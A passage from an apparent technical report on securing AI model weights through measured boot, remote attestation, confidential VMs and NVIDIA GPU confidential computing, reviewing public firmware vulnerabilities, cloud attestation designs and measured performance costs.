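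1. It gets the new reference values, either from the manufacturer in a signed manifest or by installing the update on an isolated test server.
2. It adds them to the KMS's list and keeps the old values there for now.
3. It seals each disk key again, this time to the values that the server will have after the update.
4. It updates a few servers, confirms that they start and get their keys, and then updates the rest.
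5. It removes the old values. If it leaves them on the list, an intruder can reinstall the old firmware and use its known flaws.

A TPM can also seal the disk key so that it releases the key for any set of register values the provider has signed. Step 3 then needs one signature for all the servers instead of a change on each one. However, the signing key becomes a valuable target, and old signed values keep working unless the provider adds a version counter. With either method, the provider should store a recovery key for each disk somewhere else.

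Identical servers can share reference values only because they can produce identical register values. TianoCore's rules keep serial numbers, clock times and fan speeds out of the measurements. Register 1 can still differ between identical servers because it includes the boot order, which a technician can change by accident. A provider that seals disk keys to register 1 can therefore expect some lockouts that aren't caused by an attack.

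The Microsoft certificates that most machines use for secure boot date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026. Machines without the 2023 replacements still start normally, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) says administrators of Windows servers must begin the update by hand. Adding a certificate changes db and therefore register 7, so a provider that seals keys to register 7 needs new reference values first. But a server that has only Microsoft's 2011 certificate for Linux boot loaders, which expired on June 27, will not start from a new shim that Microsoft has signed only with the 2023 certificate.

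### Old boot loaders with valid signatures

In March 2023 ESET confirmed that BlackLotus, a malicious program that loads before the operating system, could infect fully updated Windows machines with Secure Boot on. It carried an old copy of Microsoft's boot loader with a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Microsoft had not revoked the old copies, so their signatures were still valid. It began to offer revocations in May 2023, and in 2024 it introduced version numbers that let its boot loader reject outdated copies. Measured boot would have shown the attack because it records the boot loader's hash in register 4, and the old boot loader has a different hash.

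ESET found the same weakness in Linux boot loaders in 2026. Eleven old versions of shim, signed for companies including Red Hat and Oracle, could start unapproved code on any machine that accepted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' software. The machine didn't need to have Linux installed, because an attacker could supply the shim file. ESET reported the problem in February, and Microsoft revoked all eleven versions on June 9. The certificate's expiry later that month wouldn't have blocked them, because UEFI Secure Boot ignores expiry dates. Here too, register 4 would have shown the old shim.

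Revocation lags partly because dbx is small. ESET cites the BootHole flaws of 2020, whose revocations took up 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available. Newer versions of shim therefore enforce a minimum version number for each component, which takes far less space, but versions before 15.3 can't enforce these minimums. Nobody can reliably say how many other old shims are still valid, because Microsoft's signing process had no public record before 2017. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, called the findings "a solid rebuke of the entire secure boot model" in TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight*.

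An AI provider has a better option than most computer owners, because its servers run only a few software images. It can remove Microsoft's certificates from db, install its own, and sign its own boot loader. It has to test the change first, because drivers on network cards and GPUs often carry Microsoft signatures.

### Test keys, logos and a forgotten tool

The platform key is the highest key in UEFI Secure Boot. Its owner can approve changes to the keys that control db and dbx. In July 2024 Binarly's *PKfail* reported that manufacturers had shipped almost 900 device models with test keys that they should have replaced. The firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024 and contained 22 different test keys. Someone had posted the private half of one platform key in a public code repository in December 2022. Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* reported that the leak affected more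 than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro. Manufacturers issued new firmware, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, pointed users to a tool for replacing the key.

Register 7 records the platform key, so a verifier with a list of test keys could have found the affected machines at any time in those 12 years. A provider that took its reference values from a new server would have approved the test key. It would still have noticed an attack, because adding an attacker's certificate to db changes register 7.

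Key leaks have also affected Boot Guard, which is higher up the chain of trust (Pagani, 2025). Its keys are harder to replace than a platform key because the manufacturer records them permanently in fuses.

Pagani was also among the discoverers of LogoFAIL, which Binarly disclosed in late 2023. UEFI firmware often shows the manufacturer's logo during start-up, and flaws in the code that decoded the logo let attackers run their own code by supplying a specially made picture. Firmware from AMI, Insyde and Phoenix was vulnerable, which affected hundreds of models from Lenovo, Intel, Acer and others. The fix was new firmware with safer decoding. The chain of trust failed at the UEFI firmware, which accepted a picture without checking its signature. Measured boot would reveal the changed picture only if the firmware included it in its measurements. Otherwise the approved firmware would have its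 usual hash, and the attacker's code could then falsify every later measurement.

CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (September 2026) described a maintenance tool that many manufacturers leave in their firmware. The tool can alter memory, including the values the firmware checks to see whether Secure Boot is on. Manufacturers normally block the tool when Secure Boot is on, but an intruder who could change the boot settings could bypass the block. The problem affected AMI, Gigabyte, Cisco's UCS servers and some products with Insyde firmware. AMI supplied a patch, which Gigabyte scheduled for release by mid-July, and Cisco published its own advisory. CERT/CC still listed the status of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro as unknown.

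The failure was again in the UEFI firmware, which runs programs from its own flash memory without the usual signature check. But TianoCore's code records any such program in register 4 before starting it, even when the firmware containing it has already been measured. On servers that follow this rule, the register would show that the tool had run. A verifier should distrust any measurements recorded after that entry.

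### BMC flaws the host's TPM can miss

On March 11, 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, which many server makers use. The flaw let an attacker on the network take full control of a BMC without a password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and lists versions 12.0 to 12.6 among those affected. AMI issued a patch, which server makers had to build into their own updates. On June 25, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

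The BMC's login check failed here, but the start-up checks did not. The host's TPM would have no record of the login. If the attacker then replaced the host's UEFI firmware, register 0 would change at the next start. A change to the BMC's own firmware would show only if something measured that firmware. Such a change can outlast the attacker's access. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that altered BMC firmware could stay on a rented server when the cloud company passed the server to its next customer.

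Supermicro's BMCs had a flaw in their signature check, which read a table inside the uploaded firmware to find out which parts the signature covered. Binarly's researchers could change the table so that the check examined the genuine parts while the BMC installed altered ones. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025, but the researchers got around it, and the next round of fixes was also bypassed. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, confirmed that the January 2026 updates fixed the flaw on the two boards he examined, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F.

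Two weaknesses remained. Supermicro kept the same signing key, so signatures on the vulnerable versions are still valid and only other checks prevent someone from installing them. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass them. Ivanov (2025) reported that one of the 2025 flaws also defeated the BMC's hardware root of trust. A separate chip that hashed all the firmware the BMC actually ran would have exposed the change. The host's TPM would have shown it only if the manufacturer had included the BMC in the TPM's measurements.

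### BadAML

A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine run as a trusted execution environment (TEE). The operating system inside, called the guest, needs a description of its virtual hardware. The host supplies this in ACPI tables, the same format that firmware uses on physical machines. The tables can contain small programs in a language called AML, which the guest's kernel runs.

*BadAML* (Takekoshi et al., 2025) showed that a malicious host can use these programs to run arbitrary code inside the guest. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the guest's own kernel runs the programs, and the hardware decrypts memory for that kernel.

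The protection fails when the host passes the tables to the guest. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at the company Ritual, Google Cloud passes the tables through a channel it doesn't measure, and it publishes no signed reference values for them. A customer's verifier would therefore see approved firmware and an approved kernel even during the attack. Intel's TDX, one of the main technologies for confidential virtual machines, can measure the tables if the cloud company configures it to. The customer would then need reference values for each size of virtual machine, because the tables change with the number of processors and the amount of memory.

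Takekoshi and colleagues proposed letting AML programs access only unencrypted memory, which is all that legitimate ones use. This made each memory access by an AML program 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows, but their slides describe the overall slowdown as negligible because such accesses are few and occur mostly at start-up. In *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, Meyer (2026) reproduced the attack on Contrast, a system for running software in confidential VMs, and stopped it with the same restriction. In April 2026 the company Privasys proposed a similar restriction in a Linux kernel patch. A company that rents confidential VMs can build the restriction into its own kernel, and a verifier can then confirm from the kernel's measurement that the protection is present.

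## Checking a server from a distance

Measured boot leaves a record inside the server, but the KMS that holds the key to the weights is a different machine. The KMS has to verify that the record came from the server now requesting the key and isn't a copy someone saved last month.

Suppose an inference server has started as a confidential VM and needs the key. A typical exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
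2. The server creates a new key pair in its protected memory. It hashes the nonce and the new public key together and asks the hardware for an attestation report that includes this hash.
3. The hardware adds the server's measurements and its own firmware versions, and signs everything with its attestation key.
4. The server sends the report, the public key and the certificates to the verifier, which checks them.
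5. If every check succeeds, the verifier signs a result that contains the server's public key and expires after, say, five minutes. The KMS checks this result and sends the key to the weights, encrypted to that public key.

### What each check prevents

The certificate chain must lead from the report's signing key to a root certificate that the verifier already holds. If the verifier doesn't check this, an attacker can make a signing key in ordinary software and write any report. The verifier must also check whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain. Otherwise someone who extracted the key from one genuine chip can keep signing false reports after the manufacturer discovers the theft. A verifier that skips the revocation check whenever the revocation service is unreachable has the same problem, because an intruder on the network can block the connection.

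The nonce prevents replay of old reports. An intruder who breaks into a running server could steal the private key from step 2 and save the matching report. Restarting the server would remove the intruder, but without a nonce, the intruder could still present the saved report from another machine and decrypt the reply with the stolen key.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces. The hardware can sign a timestamp, but many TEEs have no trusted clock. Or a central service can send every server and verifier the same value and replace it at regular intervals. A verifier then doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each server, which helps in a large fleet, but an attacker can reuse a report until the value changes.

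Including the public key in the report prevents a relay attack. An intruder's machine could forward the nonce to an approved server, obtain a genuine report and present it as its own. If the KMS replied unencrypted to whoever sent the report, the intruder would get the decryption key for the weights. Instead, the KMS encrypts its reply with the public key in the report, so only the approved server can decrypt it. The approved server's software must therefore never put a stranger's public key into a report.

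If a verifier ignores firmware versions, an attacker can reinstall old processor firmware and exploit its known flaws. The attestation report would list the old version accurately, but the verifier would not act on it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that a verifier should treat machines with outdated firmware as insecure as soon as a fix exists. A provider that followed this rule strictly would lose the use of every unpatched server at once, so providers need either spare capacity or a short, fixed grace period.

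If the verifier doesn't compare the measurements with reference values, genuine and fully patched hardware can pass while running the attacker's software. Replaying the event log confirms the hashes in it, but not the label that gives each event's type, because the firmware doesn't hash that label. An attacker can change a label and mislead a program that trusts it. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* recommends using an established library for this reason.

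The policy covers facts the measurements don't establish, such as which machines belong to the provider and whether debugging is on. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, found an example when it audited Google's Confidential Space, which runs customers' containers in confidential VMs. Google offers a debug version of the system image for testing. A customer who sets up an AWS account to accept Confidential Space's signed results must require the word "STABLE" in them. Otherwise, software running on the debug image can get into the account too.

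Results have to expire because otherwise an intruder who took over a server after it passed could still use the old result. But short lifetimes mean that servers need the verifier often, and a restarted server can't get its keys while the verifier is down. A provider will therefore want several verifiers, and has to protect each one's signing key, since a thief could use it to approve any machine. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that, before trusting a verifier, the relying party can require it to attest to its own state.

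### What the hardware signs

| Report | What the signature covers | Where the signing key is | Who certifies the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | One hash of the chosen registers, and a nonce | The TPM | The TPM maker or owner, or the cloud company if the TPM is virtual |
| Intel TDX quote | The VM's firmware at launch, run-time registers, VM settings, and 64 bytes that the VM supplies | A protected Intel program on the same CPU | Intel |
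| AMD SEV-SNP report | The VM's contents at launch, firmware versions, VM settings, and 64 bytes that the VM supplies | AMD's security processor | AMD |
| AWS Nitro document | Registers, the time, and optionally a nonce, a public key and other data | AWS's Nitro system | AWS |

Intel produces the signed report in two stages. The TDX module, Intel's code for isolating confidential VMs, collects the values into an unsigned report. The VM passes this to a separate program called the Quoting Enclave, which signs it with an attestation key. A second key, derived from secrets in the CPU's fuses, certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the second key. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same route.

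For AMD's report, the security processor measures the VM once, before the VM's firmware runs, and this measurement never changes. If it covers only the firmware, approved firmware could load any kernel without changing the report. One solution is to include the kernel in the launch measurement. VPSBG, a small hosting company, does this, so its measurement depends on the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and the number of virtual processors.

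Google's solution is a virtual TPM that records the boot loader and kernel. Google's hypervisor runs this TPM, so a customer relies on AMD to measure the firmware and on Google to measure the kernel. Intel's TDX avoids this split because it has run-time registers, which later stages of start-up extend as they would a TPM's. Google Cloud therefore classes TDX as hardware-attested and AMD's SEV-SNP as a hybrid.

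AMD's signing keys also differ between clouds. According to enclaive, which sells confidential-computing software, Azure and Google use a key derived from a secret in the chip, while AWS uses one derived from a seed that AMD maintains. A verifier that supports all three clouds therefore needs to handle certificates for both kinds of key.

### Azure, Google Cloud and AWS

The most detailed comparison of the three is *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by the engineer at Ritual, which rents these services. It concludes that customers of all three have to trust the operator. The companies' documentation supports this conclusion but corrects or updates some details.

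Azure runs a layer of Microsoft software called a paravisor inside each confidential VM. The paravisor has more privileges than the customer's operating system and provides a virtual TPM. Microsoft describes the attestation evidence as two linked reports. The AMD or Intel hardware signs a report that covers the paravisor and the UEFI firmware, and the virtual TPM signs a quote that covers the customer's operating system.

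The hardware report includes a hash that covers the virtual TPM's public key, which links the report to that TPM. A verifier that didn't check this link could accept a genuine hardware report alongside a quote from a fake TPM. Intel's verification service rejects a quote from Azure's virtual TPM if the TDX evidence is missing. Azure also certifies the virtual TPM's key, though BlindLlama's developers had found no such endorsement on the Azure TPM they used. A customer who checks only Azure's certificate is relying on Microsoft alone.

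Microsoft uses the phrase "opaque to the user" for the automatic check that Azure runs as a VM starts. The engineer at Ritual criticises Azure for describing its attestation process that way, but customers can also request the evidence and check it themselves. A stronger criticism is that customers can't tell from the paravisor's hash what the paravisor does. *Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs momentum* (simranparkhe, 2025), on Microsoft's blog, announced the first Azure confidential VMs with an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL, but according to the engineer, Microsoft offers no way to rebuild OpenHCL and get the hash that appears in the report.

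Google adds no paravisor to its TDX machines, so Intel's hardware measures Google's UEFI firmware directly. Google publishes a signed list of expected measurements, with a separate value for each memory size on Intel and each number of processors on AMD. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to run the whole check with free tools. Customers request a quote over a 64-byte nonce, check the quote against Intel's certificates and revocation lists, then compare the firmware measurement with Google's signed value.

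Customers can also download the firmware. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how to confirm that the file matches the measurement but gives no instructions for building it from source. The firmware is Google's own version of the open-source edk2 code, and the Ritual engineer reports that Google builds it with internal tools. So customers can take the firmware apart to study it but can't compare it with readable source code.

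One of the engineer's criticisms of Google is now out of date. In the comparison, the engineer found nothing in a TDX quote to show that the machine belonged to Google, but Google has since published a registry of its TDX hosts. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum network, already uses the registry in its verification.

AWS has the simplest evidence to check. Its Nitro Enclaves are isolated VMs that a customer splits off from a larger one, and AWS's hypervisor supplies a single signed document for each. In *Verifying the root of trust*, AWS tells verifiers to follow the chain to its root certificate, which lasts 30 years, and to turn off revocation checks. Each enclave's certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it, according to AWS's Compute Blog. Expiry therefore replaces revocation, and a verifier that ignored expiry dates would accept documents signed with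 a key stolen years ago.

In September 2025, AWS (2025) extended attestation from enclaves to ordinary VMs on EC2, its main computing service. These can include machines with GPUs, which matters more to AI companies. The customer builds a system image, records its expected measurements and enters them in AWS's KMS. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains which registers to use:

- Register 4 identifies the exact boot program, which contains hashes of the software it may load. The customer also has to check register 12, which covers the start-up options, or an attacker could change those options and still pass.
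- Register 7 identifies the certificate that signs the boot program. The customer can then update the image without changing the KMS policy, but old images with known flaws will also pass until the customer replaces the certificate.

AWS KMS ignores the nonce, according to AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*. It encrypts its reply with the public key in the document, so a thief who has only the document can't read the reply.

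On a physical server, a change in register 0 would reveal new firmware, but customers can't detect new firmware this way on AWS or Google VMs. Registers 0 and 1 always hold the same values on AWS, even after AWS changes its boot code, and Google leaves the full firmware out of register 0 of its virtual TPM. Google's customers can use the AMD or Intel measurement instead, but the Nitro document has no equivalent for AWS's customers.

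The Ritual engineer doesn't count Nitro as a TEE in Intel's or AMD's sense, because AWS's hypervisor provides the isolation. AWS (2026) has since launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, with a mathematical proof that it keeps VMs apart. The proof addresses bugs in the isolation code, but customers still rely on AWS's signature to know that their server runs that code.

An AI company that rents from Azure or Google is much better protected from a rogue administrator than from the cloud company itself. Someone who takes over the hypervisor can't forge Intel's or AMD's signature, but the cloud company writes the firmware or paravisor inside the VM. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says customers can use Google's own verification service "if your trust model allows it". A customer who wants to use the hardware evidence to check Google itself should run the verifier elsewhere.

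### What a passing report leaves open

A measurement identifies code but can't show that it is safe, so a server whose approved software has an exploitable bug will still pass. The hardware's own code can have bugs too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google and Intel spent part of 2025 reviewing version 1.5 of the TDX module, which had gained support for moving running VMs between hosts and for running VMs inside other VMs. Each such feature adds code that every TDX customer has to rely on.

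Approved code can also behave differently if someone changes its settings. Gloria Z notes that the security company Trail of Bits stressed this risk in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. If an environment variable can turn on logging of users' messages, and no measurement covers that variable, an operator can read the messages without changing any hash. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, puts a hash of its configuration file in the kernel's start-up options, which the hardware measures. The first program to run then enforces the file's requirements.

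A report also can't show that a server has remained uncompromised since it started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* says that an instance's measurements reflect its initial boot state, so later changes to its software appear only after a restart, if they survive it. Requesting a new report every hour doesn't solve this, because the nonce only proves that the signature is new. The hardware may have recorded the measurements months ago.

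Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can normally open a command line inside a running container. Schambach and colleagues point out that this also works inside a confidential VM, so an administrator can read sensitive data without exploiting a bug, and the VM's report stays valid. Their system, ENCLAVEX, adds a module to the VM's kernel that measures the AI application as it runs. It releases keys only to that application and disables tools for copying its memory. The researchers found no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential VM.

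This protects against an administrator with Kubernetes access, but an intruder who takes over the kernel can bypass the module. Linux can also record files as it opens them, but an attack that runs entirely in memory may never open a new file. Providers can reduce the risk by leaving remote login, command shells and package managers out of the image, and by restarting servers regularly from a read-only copy.

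A matching hash doesn't show that a program was built from its published source code. Someone could publish clean source, add a back door during the build and list the altered program's hash as the reference value. The surest remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. VPSBG offers this for the firmware in its measured VMs, so its customers can calculate the expected measurement themselves.

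Microsoft's Signing Transparency service is a weaker remedy. It is a public ledger that nobody can edit without leaving evidence, where Microsoft's teams can record a build's measurements and the version of the source code they say they used. A receipt proves that the entry is in the ledger and met the ledger's rules, but not that the source produced the program. If a customer's verifier refuses any program without an entry, Microsoft would have to record an altered version where auditors could find it, which makes it harder to give that customer one secretly.

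## Extending the check to GPUs, other accelerators and whole racks

A CPU's attestation report covers a virtual machine and the processor it runs on. But a model's weights spend most of their time in the memory of a GPU, which has its own processors and firmware and connects to the CPU over PCIe, the standard link for add-in devices. A host administrator can normally read and change the GPU's settings and memory over that link. Someone who controlled the host could therefore copy the weights out of the GPU while the server still produced a valid CPU report.

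A confidential VM can't share its memory directly with a GPU, because the CPU encrypts that memory and blocks devices from accessing it. The VM can encrypt data before sending it to a disk or network card, since these devices only store or deliver it. But a GPU has to compute with the model's weights, so it must be able to decrypt them. Before giving the device a key, the VM needs evidence that it is a real GPU with approved firmware.

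NVIDIA's solution is GPU confidential computing, which it introduced with its Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and continued in Blackwell (B200 and B300) and Rubin. Gu and colleagues, who reconstructed the H100's chain of keys, also worked out much of the rest of the design by instrumenting NVIDIA's driver and comparing the results with the company's patents.

### From power-on to a ready GPU

On an H100 attached to a confidential VM, the sequence is roughly this:

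1. **Signed firmware.** Start-up code fixed in the GPU checks the signature on the firmware of the GPU's first security processor. Some boards have a separate root-of-trust chip that checks it too. That processor then checks the next piece of firmware, which NVIDIA ships with its driver. The driver leaves this piece in ordinary memory, where the host could alter it, so the GPU makes its own copy and checks NVIDIA's signature on the copy.
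2. **A shared secret.** The driver inside the VM opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity, report its measurements and agree on keys. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines and directions.
3. **A firewall.** The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a "compute protected region", which takes up most of its memory.
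4. **The report.** A verifier program in the VM requests the GPU's certificates and checks them. It then requests a report signed with the GPU's attestation key, which the device key in the GPU's fuses certifies. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or configuration, and also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier uses those versions to download NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values. It checks the signatures on the lists and compares every hash. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.
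6. **Ready state.** If everything matches, software in the VM can switch the GPU to its ready state, and applications can start using it.

Software in the VM takes the last step, so the GPU doesn't ensure that anyone has checked it. A KMS that receives only the CPU's report must therefore confirm that the VM's measured software requires the GPU check. Alternatively, a remote verifier can examine both reports. NVIDIA runs a service that does this, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Either way, the verifier must also establish that the GPU report comes from the GPU attached to this VM, not one in another machine.

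A provider that runs its own verifier still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation status. It also has to accept NVIDIA's judgement of the firmware, most of which is closed-source.

### What NVIDIA encrypts and what it only blocks

To load weights, the VM encrypts a block of them and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the VM and the GPU can reach. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the block over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every transfer, so an old block fails the check if someone resends it.

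The weights are unencrypted once they are in GPU memory, where the firewall keeps the host from accessing them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data as staying encrypted in GPU memory too, but it is a performance study that did not examine the security design, so the architecture that Gu and colleagues reconstructed is better evidence.

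The difference matters for physical attacks. The GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes opening the package to probe it. An attacker who did this without destroying the chip could read the weights. Restricting access also doesn't by itself prevent Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells.

Gu and colleagues also tested how well the firewall and the encrypted link work. They read the GPU's entire 16 MB register window in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 1,042 of them still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't judge whether exposing them is safe. On the link, the researchers found six kinds of traffic:

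| Traffic between VM and GPU | Protection | What a malicious host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Contents encrypted | Follow the queue, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers by the driver | Encrypted | Estimate the size of a transfer from its timing |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted | See when an error occurs |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Mostly encrypted | See and alter the queue of a set-up channel, whose commands are signed |
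| Orders to erase memory | Signed, not encrypted | See the orders and tamper with the signal that erasure has finished |
| CUDA traffic, including weights and user data | Closed-source | Unknown |

The confirmed leaks mostly reveal what the GPU is doing and when, and none exposes model weights. Changes to the command queue could also disrupt the GPU's work. The researchers reported all of the leaks to NVIDIA.

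The last row matters most, because weights travel by the one route whose code the researchers couldn't inspect. Later measurements suggest that CUDA does encrypt this data. While copying 8.25 GiB out of a GPU, Asad and Grunseid recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption routine, covering 8.44 GiB in total. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) switched off the CPU's fast encryption instructions, and the transfer rate fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. Both results show that bulk data goes through the encryption, but they don't rule out flaws in it.

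### From one GPU to eight

GPUs that share a large model exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through NVSwitch chips. The first releases of GPU confidential computing didn't cover these links, and a confidential VM could have only one GPU.

NVIDIA's next step for Hopper was Protected PCIe mode, which became generally available with CUDA 12.8, according to NVIDIA. One confidential VM gets all eight GPUs in a server and the switches between them. The GPUs encrypt traffic to and from the CPU but not traffic between GPUs, because NVIDIA judged that encrypting that as well would slow them down too much. No other customer shares the links, so the main remaining danger is that someone taps them or takes over a switch. That danger is serious for a provider that worries about technicians in a rented data centre. A customer who needs only two GPUs still has to take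 all eight.

Blackwell added encryption on NVLink and a way to divide a server. Fabric Manager, which runs on the host, programs the switches to form partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and each partition can go to a different confidential VM. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang found 15 permitted partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. They ran two confidential VMs at the same time, each with two GPUs, and each VM could see only its own. Inside one VM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s, about 45 times as fast as one program could send data from the VM to a GPU.

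Yin and Wang couldn't test computation on the eight-GPU partition because of a bug in Fabric Manager. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight confidential GPUs on a B200 server.

The tenant, meaning the customer whose VM uses the partition, can check the CPU's report, a report from each GPU, whether confidential mode is on, and whether the links it can see are healthy. But Yin and Wang found that a tenant on a B300 can't verify which Fabric Manager program set up the partition, how the host configured that program, or the switches' routing tables, which determine where NVLink traffic goes. The tenant has to trust the host for all of these.

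Yin and Wang didn't demonstrate an attack through this gap. NVLink encryption should limit the damage if GPUs share keys only with others in the same partition, because misrouted traffic would still be encrypted. The gap is still a concern because confidential VMs are meant to avoid trusting the host. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into a separate VM that can be attested. An AI company that owns its servers can already do part of this by using measured boot to check the host that runs Fabric Manager, but a company that rents a partition usually can't.

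### Whole racks

The current system, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA describes it as a single security domain that includes the links between the chips. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. It went into production in 2026, and CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Nebius are among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

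A rack with encrypted links still needs a way to be attested as a whole. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026) lists attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system among the challenges. One difficulty is the number of processors that must pass. If each of the 108 processors had a 99.9% chance of passing on a given day, independently of the others, all of them would pass on only about 90% of days. A provider would lose a lot of capacity if it rejected the whole rack because one GPU had outdated firmware, so it needs a policy for excluding single GPUs. It also needs evidence about the switches and their routing, or the problem found on the B300 will recur on a larger scale.

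On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). "Bare metal" means the customer gets the whole machine instead of a VM. NVIDIA says the AI lab operates and verifies the environment itself, so it doesn't have to trust the company that owns the data centre. This could help with the fabric gap, because a lab that controls the host could also run and measure Fabric Manager. But the lab would then have to verify the host's entire start-up, including parts such as the BMC that it could ignore with a confidential VM.

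### What the protection costs

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own work. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured multiplication of large matrices at 0.998 of its normal speed, and reads and writes to GPU memory at 0.91. Traffic between the VM and the GPU slowed much more, from 55 to 11 GB/s for a single program.

Throughput fell by 13.0% to 27.6% on a B300 serving language models at full load. It fell by only 1.1% in a test with a low, fixed rate of requests, because the link was idle most of the time. The largest slowdown came when the serving software brought back stored results from earlier parts of a conversation, which it sometimes keeps in CPU memory to save space on the GPU. The wait for the first word of an answer then more than doubled, from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

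Programs that use a GPU normally start many data copies at once and carry on with other work until the copies finish. Confidential mode slows them down because copies from the same program mostly run one after another, and the program has to wait for each one. Yin and Wang found that using 16 queues to send tiny copies gave no gain over using one.

vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, makes about six small copies from the CPU to the GPU every time it generates another round of tokens (pieces of words). In one profile, 1,138 of these copies slowed from 32 to 1,389 microseconds each. Together they accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

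vLLM also tries to save time by copying out one round of tokens while preparing the next. This normally saves about 3 milliseconds per round, but in confidential mode it costs about 4. Turning the feature off takes one command-line option. In Yin and Wang's main test, this raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode, so it recovered 57% of the loss.

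A 30-line patch that moves the waiting to a separate thread did better under heavy load. It raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without confidential mode. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap and reached 92% of normal speed. Yin and Wang overstate this result when they write that the patch closes up to 92% of the gap.

Model loading improved the most. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, took 287 seconds to load on the confidential B300 with vLLM's standard loader. Yin and Wang wrote a loader that gets around the queue by sending data through eight separate CUDA sessions at once. It took 8.4 seconds, not counting the time to open the sessions in advance. Confidential mode doesn't account for all of the 287 seconds, since running the standard loader with eight threads cut the time to 57 seconds. Yin and Wang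 give no time for the standard loader with confidential mode off.

Many of these figures come from single runs, because Yin and Wang had the B300 only for a limited time. The exact percentages are uncertain, since the same model lost 13% in one test and 26% in another with different settings. The explanation is better supported, because the same queueing appeared on a smaller Blackwell card and on an H200.

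Asad and Grunseid's headline figure was a smaller loss, 1–3% for well-configured serving on B200 GPUs. They also found losses of 30–40% with standard software, so the two studies' overall results are closer than their headline figures.

| Measured by | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | Standard vLLM at full load, one B300 | 13.0–27.6% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Standard SGLang (another serving program), one B200 | 34–39% less throughput |
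| Asad and Grunseid | Patched SGLang, one B200 | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5%, across ten request sizes |
| Asad and Grunseid | Patched SGLang, eight B200s, long answers | About 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training, eight B200s, 16-bit numbers | Steps take 11–13% longer |
| NVIDIA | Tuned SGLang on a B300 server | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |

All three sources have a commercial interest. Yin and Wang work at Phala and Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai, which are both confidential-computing companies, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. For their main result, Asad and Grunseid ran the eight-GPU test five times per setting in two separate sessions, which gave losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. Most of their other measurements come from single runs, with about two percentage points of noise.

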